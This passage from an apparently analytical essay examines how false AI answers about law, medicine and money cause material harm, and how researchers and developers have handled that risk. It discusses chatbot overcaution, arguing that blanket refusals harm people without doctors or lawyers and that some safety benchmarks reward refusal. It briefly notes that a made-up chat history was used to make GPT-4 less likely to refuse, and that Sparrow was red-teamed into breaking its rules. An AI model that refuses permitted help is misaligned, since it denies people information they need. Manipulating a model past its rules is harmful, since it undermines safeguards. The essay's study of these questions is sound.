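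Many of them received only a warning. In May 2025, for example, a US Tax Court judge told a self-represented litigant that citing non-existent cases again could lead to sanctions, but imposed none. New York judges have also avoided large fines for non-lawyers, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026). Lawyers have fared worse. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. These sums include both fines and orders to pay an opponent's legal fees.

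Oscar Brownfield's case shows how a layperson can lose money through false legal answers. He was representing himself in a dispute with his employer, an Oklahoma school district, and used AI to help write a motion that accused the district's lawyers of knowingly filing false claims. The lawyers found that the motion cited fictitious cases. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyers asked for $7,000 to cover their time, and that a magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500 and warned him in March 2026.

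Brownfield's case comes close to establishing all four links. The answer was false, he filed it, and he would not have received that fine without the fictitious cases. His belief that the cases were real is an inference, but a safe one, since he had little to gain by citing cases that the other side could look up. His motion also failed, but that may have had nothing to do with AI. The DeepMind papers describe a hypothetical person who misunderstands the law on drugs or weapons and commits a crime. Brownfield was mistaken about what courts had decided, and the consequence was much milder, but he was still an ordinary person who was harmed by acting on false legal information.

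Other people without lawyers have lost more, but in their cases it is harder to say how much of the loss was due to AI. A father in a family case in England had to pay £5,900 in costs, which Charlotin records as "partly for relying on faked cases". In Mississippi, a woman named Newbern sued a school district and a police officer. The judge dismissed her federal claims against the officer partly because of her invented cases, but also because she had not shown that the officer broke clearly established law, so she might have lost anyway. According to Charlotin's entry for *Mojtabavi v. Blinken*, a California court dismissed the whole case after multiple fake citations. The dismissal was "with prejudice", which means that the person could not bring the case again.

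The evidence linking a case to an AI's answer can also be weak. Newbern neither admitted to using AI nor named a tool, and the court seems to have inferred that she had used it from how neatly the invented cases fitted her argument. In England, the High Court ordered a former solicitor to pay more than £24,000 in costs. He said he had found his non-existent cases through Google. Among the US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 321 in which the database lists the tool as "implied" and 145 as "unidentified". As in the bromide case, the legal evidence usually shows what the person did much more clearly than what the chatbot wrote.

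The papers describe a user who acts on a bad answer, but a client can also suffer for a false answer that only the lawyer read. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, a federal court found fabricated authorities in the plaintiffs' filings, imposed a $15,500 penalty and dismissed their claims with prejudice. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* lists other violations that contributed to the outcome, including a false word count. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because their clients were right on the merits.

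Specialists disagree about how serious the problem is. Willison (2025) quotes Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who analysed the database, as calling it a scandal that AI tools had let down so many people who could not afford a lawyer. In Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, she says the problem is becoming widespread enough for courts to treat it as a core issue. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, "all things considered". Both may be right, since a few thousand cases are a tiny part of the world's litigation but can still seriously harm the people in them.

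The number of cases may also be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, which is plausible, but the recent counts may still rise. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and late November, more than the whole fourth-quarter count, so some of the additions were probably older decisions.

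### Financial advice

Financial losses should be easier to measure than most harms because they are amounts of money. *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024, is a good example. In November 2022, after a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction after buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

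*Moffatt* establishes all four links more clearly than any of the medical or legal cases, because there was a record of the chatbot's answer and the tribunal ruled on what followed from it. This makes it good evidence that people act on a chatbot's false answers about money. It is poor evidence about LMs, though, because the chatbot may not have used one. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many company chatbots chose from replies that staff had written in advance.

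The eight states' suits against OpenAI also allege financial harms, among which Bernard and Hendrix list poor tax advice. If the states can show that somebody followed such advice and paid a penalty as a result, this would be a clear case of material harm. The allegation alone does not yet establish any of the links between false advice and harm.

### Benefits and rates

The DeepMind papers deliberately leave out benefits, but the cases that went wrong can't alone show whether people are better or worse off with an LM's advice. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults, around 40 million people, consulted AI chatbots about health at least once a month. One case of bromide poisoning among so many users is almost no evidence of the typical result. Success stories are equally weak evidence, including a 2023 newspaper report, which Bean and colleagues also cite, that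 ChatGPT had identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed.

To turn a count into a rate, one has to divide it by the number of times people used an LM for the same purpose. For court filings, both numbers are uncertain. Charlotin can list only the errors that a court noticed and wrote about. Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, excluding debt collection cases. If AI use is anywhere near as common elsewhere, courts have caught invented material in only a small fraction of AI-assisted cases.

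Charlotin's quarterly count fell by 19 per cent between the first and third quarters of 2026, but this decline is also hard to interpret without knowing how many AI-assisted documents people filed. If they filed more over that period, the rate of detected errors fell faster than the count. But if judges grew tired of writing about fake citations, the true rate may not have fallen.

A rate of harm would still not show whether people would have done better without the LM. Researchers need a comparison group to find that out, and Bean and colleagues had one. Participants chose the right response 43 per cent of the time across the whole experiment, with no significant difference between those who used an LM and those who did not. If the researchers had studied only the LM users, they could easily have blamed the models for many mistakes that people also make with a search engine.

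However, the LM users did worse at naming the conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group, which was also better at spotting the most serious conditions. The control group could use web search or their own knowledge, so the result counts against the chatbots of 2024. It might have been different for people who had neither.

Equal averages can also hide harm to individuals. Suppose that, out of 100 people, an LM caused ten to make a wrong decision instead of the right one, and did the reverse for ten others. The two groups in the experiment would have the same score, yet ten people would have suffered the kind of harm that the DeepMind papers describe. Bean and colleagues' results on the choice of response are consistent both with this and with the models having changed nobody's choice.

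The alternative to using AI matters even more in law. Hicks points out that people often turn to AI because they can't get a lawyer, so somebody like Brownfield should be compared with what he would have written alone. He might have filed a weaker motion and avoided the fine, or not filed one at all. But another person using the same tool might have understood a court form or met a deadline they would otherwise have missed, and no judge would have had reason to write a decision about it.

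## Which remedies did the papers propose, and how has the category been used since?

The 2021 paper offers no specific remedy for material harm. Its entry ends with the question of how accurate a model must be before people can safely use it. The 2022 paper lists remedies, most of which would make answers more accurate or easier to check. Only one, giving a blank response to questions in sensitive domains, is specific to this risk, and developers have since moved far from that approach.

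### Making answers more accurate

Weidinger and colleagues begin their 2022 list of remedies with larger models, but a few paragraphs later they write that scale "will likely be insufficient". Both statements can be true if larger models make fewer errors without eliminating them. Scale is still an awkward remedy for this risk, because a larger model could give fewer wrong answers while making people more likely to act on the ones it still gives.

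Another remedy is to make the model give references so that readers can check its claims. The 2022 paper cites work by Menick and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called GopherCite to support each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page. Human raters judged 80 per cent of its answers to a set of factual questions to be good and properly supported. This rose to 90 per cent when the model could decline to answer the third of questions it was least sure about. Copying the passage from a real page prevents invented citations like those in Charlotin's database of court decisions. But the page itself may be wrong, as Menick and colleagues point out, and the reference only helps readers who check it.

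Retrieval, a related idea, lets a model draw on a separate body of text. A system built by Borgeaud and colleagues, also at DeepMind, looked up passages similar to the text so far and used them to predict what came next. Developers could update the collection of documents without retraining the whole model. OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, instead searched the web and cited the pages it used.

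Retrieval should help most where the right answer is written down somewhere but is rare or has recently changed, such as a traffic rule or a local by-law. It can't supply information that users leave out, which was a common problem in Bickmore and colleagues' study of voice assistants. In Bean and colleagues' study, participants did poorly even with the model that searched the web.

The 2022 list also includes careful release, which generally means that a developer limits who can use a model and monitors how they use it. This might have worked with a company like Nabla, because OpenAI could have refused it access for medical diagnosis. It is much less useful for a general chatbot, which anyone can ask about a headache. The remaining suggestions, models that keep learning as facts change and better norms in the field about truth, are described too briefly to assess.

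### Blank responses and the "safe enough" question

Weidinger and colleagues suggest in one sentence that engineers could stop a model from producing output on sensitive domains. This would require a reliable way to recognise those domains. The papers' examples of weather and traffic show that dangerous questions can arise outside medicine and law, and a filter for medical words would also block harmless questions, such as a student's question about the history of surgery.

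A blank response can also cause harm because it omits all critical information, and the 2021 entry includes such omissions among the possible causes of harm. The person with aneurysm symptoms in the 2021 dialogue would be better off with a blank response than with "you are probably just hungover", since they might then ask someone else. But they would be much better off if the model told them to call an ambulance.

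Whether a model should answer therefore depends on how likely it is to be right and on what is at stake. The papers give no formula, but a simple one shows why they found the question hard. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is right, *b* the benefit of a right answer compared with what the person would otherwise do, and *h* the harm of a wrong one. Answering is better than refusing, on average, if:

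p × b > (1 − p) × h, or equivalently p > h / (h + b)

If a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, the model should answer only if it has a better than 90 per cent chance of being right. If the harm and the benefit were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Someone who can phone a doctor tonight gains little from a chatbot's answer, so the benefit, *b*, is small and the threshold is high. For someone who can't see a doctor for a month, *b* is larger. But that person may also have nobody to catch a mistake, which increases the harm, *h*, so having no other adviser does not automatically justify a lower threshold.

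Neither DeepMind paper gives numbers for the standard. The 2021 paper lists three difficulties in setting it: a wide range of people should have a say, they will disagree about what is acceptable, and somebody must decide how often to revise it. Both papers say that the requirements should be stricter where more is at stake. They also accept, without naming examples, that it may be impossible to give strong enough assurances for some uses, in which case people should not use LMs for them.

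In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers argue that a threshold is legitimate only if it comes from a suitable institution or process, such as an expert group, a democratic body or a fair deliberation centred on the people affected. They also want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret from developers, who would otherwise tune their models to pass them. The pass mark for a test can depend on how the model is used, because a factual error matters more in a news app than in one that helps people write fiction. Their account of how to choose a threshold is sensible, but they still do not specify how accurate a medical chatbot should be.

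### From refusing to answering

DeepMind soon tried a less drastic version of the blank response. In September 2022, Glaese and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the taxonomy, described Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 rules. The rules barred it from offering medical, legal or financial advice, but it could still give general information about medicine and law. It could also search the web and quote what it found. The researchers asked people to try to trick Sparrow into breaking its rules, and after training it broke them in 8 per cent of attempts.

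Sparrow's rules depend on distinguishing information from advice, which is hard to do. The sentence "Double vision with a sudden headache can be a sign of an aneurysm" is information in a textbook, but it is close to a diagnosis when given to someone who has just described those symptoms.

*Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) turned the DeepMind taxonomy into a test. It kept five of the six risk areas and collected 939 questions that the researchers thought a responsible model should not simply answer. GPT-4 wrote most of the questions, after the researchers gave it a made-up chat history to make it less likely to refuse. Material harm from misinformation is the subject of 63 of the 939 questions, and the researchers added finance to the category alongside medicine and law. Three people rated the responses of six models.

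A model can pass the test without refusing, despite the test's name. Wang and colleagues count general advice with a suitable disclaimer as safe, and they note that for a health question it can be better than no answer. By the middle of 2023, all six models tended to respond to medical, legal and financial questions in this way. Claude's responses to these questions averaged 288 words, compared with 16 words for requests for help with an illegal activity.

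Across all 939 questions, Meta's LLaMA-2 gave only three harmful responses, while GPT-4 gave 23 and ChatGLM2, a Chinese model, gave 85. These figures are hard to interpret as a measure of material harm. The researchers acknowledge that a model that refused everything would get the best score. A problem at least as serious is that their categories record whether a response includes a disclaimer but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot that wrongly dismissed a user's symptoms as a hangover might well have passed if it added that it was not a doctor.

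The category also appears in an industry benchmark, AILuminate, which MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, released in December 2024. One of its 12 hazards is "specialized advice", which covers health, law, finance and elections. Like Do-Not-Answer, AILuminate is a safety test, so it mainly measures whether a model avoids bad responses rather than whether it gives good ones.

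HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the criteria for judging a model's next reply. Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things that a good reply should avoid. Another model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets. The score for a conversation is:

score = points for the criteria met / maximum possible points

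Suppose the criteria for the aneurysm dialogue gave ten points for sending the person to emergency care, five for asking when the headache began and minus eight for suggesting a hangover. A reply that only recommended emergency care would score 10/15, or 67 per cent. A blank response would score zero, and the hangover reply would score −8/15. HealthBench therefore penalises omissions as well as errors, which fits the 2021 version of the risk better than the 2022 one.

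When HealthBench was released, OpenAI's o3 scored 60 per cent on it and GPT-4o, one of the models in Bean and colleagues' experiment, scored 32 per cent. A reply can lose points for leaving out something minor, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that 40 per cent of the answers were dangerous. An average score also can't serve as a safety threshold, because a model could raise it by giving fuller answers to routine questions while still missing the occasional emergency.

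Developers have added health features to their products, but their policies still restrict professional advice. In October 2025, OpenAI revised its usage policies to prohibit people from using its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Some news reports took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, which OpenAI denied. In January 2026, the company introduced ChatGPT Health, where users can connect their medical records and ask about them. OpenAI says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. Anthropic's policy treats health, law and finance as high-risk uses and requires businesses that offer such advice to consumers through its models to have a qualified professional review it. Anthropic also began letting users connect their health records to Claude in January 2026.

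These policies make more sense as a way to assign responsibility than as a description of what chatbots do. A user who uploads a blood test and asks what to worry about is asking for something very close to tailored medical advice, and the health products are partly meant to answer such questions.

Some US states have passed narrower laws. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI, though licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. A California law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits AI systems from implying that their health advice comes from a licensed professional. Neither law stops a general chatbot from explaining what a symptom might mean. The California law addresses one reason people might trust a false answer, but it does not make the answer more accurate.

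The case for refusal is strongest when a mistake could be irreversible and the user can't check the answer, as with the dose of a dangerous drug. A doctor or lawyer can ask follow-up questions, and can lose their licence for serious negligence. The case against refusal is that many people have no doctor or lawyer to ask. Most of the US entries in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, and many of them would have had no lawyer to turn to if a chatbot had refused to answer.

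How much a refusal harms these people depends on what they would do next. Bean and colleagues' participants would probably have lost little if the chatbots of 2024 had refused to answer, since the control group, who could search the web, did no worse. Refusals should do more harm as models improve, and they may already do more in law, where someone who searches for a court rule also has to work out whether it applies. Refusing all questions is now hard to defend in either field. A chatbot that declines to give a specific dose, but says why and still tells the user when to seek urgent help, is easier to defend.

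### What became of the category

DeepMind researchers dropped the entry within two years. Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 list of harms includes three misinformation risks: false beliefs, loss of trust in public information, and pollution of the information that people share. None is specific to medicine or law. They illustrate false beliefs with a synthetic video of a nuclear explosion that causes mass panic. The list covers images, audio and video as well as text, which may explain why deliberate or widely shared fakes replaced the example of the patient with a headache.

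In a case study at the back of the 2023 paper, the researchers still mention the older concern that people may act on false beliefs in legal, medical and other high-stakes contexts. But an evaluator who worked only from the list could easily test whether a model misleads people without asking what they do as a result. The paper's entry on overreliance doesn't cover such actions, because it is about people who become dependent on a model, and its example is the loss of critical thinking skills. Cases like Nabla's "I think you should" now fit best under persuasion and manipulation, where the example is an AI assistant that persuades someone to harm themselves.

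Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, adapted the original 2022 DeepMind taxonomy to classify 1,725 risks they had collected from 74 existing frameworks. They chose it because it was among the most comprehensive and, with its related papers, among the most cited. They sorted risks into its categories and changed the categories whenever too many risks did not fit. The main gaps were failures of AI systems themselves, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

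Material harm no longer has its own category there either. The subdomain for false or misleading information includes the physical, emotional or material harm that people may suffer when they make decisions based on false beliefs. Harm from relying on AI in a medical emergency falls under overreliance, and advice that encourages illegal acts falls under toxic content. This again separates false statements from unethical advice, two risks that the DeepMind group had merged in 2022. A person who trusts a false answer in an emergency fits both the false information and overreliance subdomains. Slattery and colleagues placed each such risk in whichever subdomain seemed most relevant.

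The repository also sorts the risks by cause, and this second scheme suits the evidence on material harm rather well. It records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, with a third option, "other", for risks that arise from the interaction between them or whose cause is unclear. Bickmore and colleagues blamed the user and the assistant jointly for some of their harmful cases, and a scheme that allowed only one cause would misdescribe those. The repository does not record how likely or severe each risk is, so it can't show whether false medical advice deserves more attention than any other entry.

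Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023) make the main criticism of such taxonomies in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*. They find them valuable as an overview but "too broad" for assessing a particular use of a model. They distinguish a hazard, such as bleach, from the harm it can do, such as a burn, and from the risk, which depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. In these terms, a false answer about medicine is a hazard, and its risk depends on who reads it and what they can do with it. The DeepMind entry contains little about either.

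Their alternative is a short document for each risk, called a risk card. It must identify who could be harmed, what kind of harm they could suffer and what has to happen first, and give real examples of harmful output. A card based on the man who developed bromide poisoning might identify the person at risk as someone who asks for a substitute for table salt. The conditions might be that the user doesn't say it is for food, that the model suggests bromide without a warning, and that the user can buy it and eats it for months. A developer could address each of these conditions, for example by having the model ask what the substitute is for.

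Risk cards also have gaps. Their category for legal harm covers only output that is illegal to produce or possess. It doesn't cover a person who breaks the law because of a model's bad advice, which is one of the DeepMind papers' central examples. The method also works best when assessors know what a model is for. Derczynski and colleagues advise assessors of a general-purpose model to go through the full set of cards, and add that models usually "are not used for *everything*". That was reasonable in early 2023, but it is much less true of today's chatbots, which the same person may ask about a rash, a tenancy dispute and a tax return.

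The DeepMind group had already conceded much of this criticism. In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues called their taxonomy "an evolving framework" and expected others to add risks, evidence and remedies. They also wrote that some questions require researchers to use social science methods to study how users interact with a model, instead of testing the model alone.

The 2023 framework develops this last point into three layers of evaluation. For misinformation, the first layer tests whether a model produces false statements, the second tests whether people who use it are misled, and the third examines the effects on society, including its trust in shared sources. Weidinger and colleagues found that most safety evaluation was still at the first layer. HealthBench, though detailed, is also at the first layer because it grades replies rather than what patients do after reading them. Bean and colleagues'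 experiment is an example of the second layer.

Who carries out the tests also matters. Weidinger and colleagues give the companies that build applications the main responsibility for studying their users, partly because those companies hold the data. Derczynski and colleagues warn that a company has a conflict of interest when it assesses its own model, which published methods can reduce but not remove. OpenAI has this conflict in medicine because it created HealthBench, builds some of the models that HealthBench ranks, and offers a health product based on those models.
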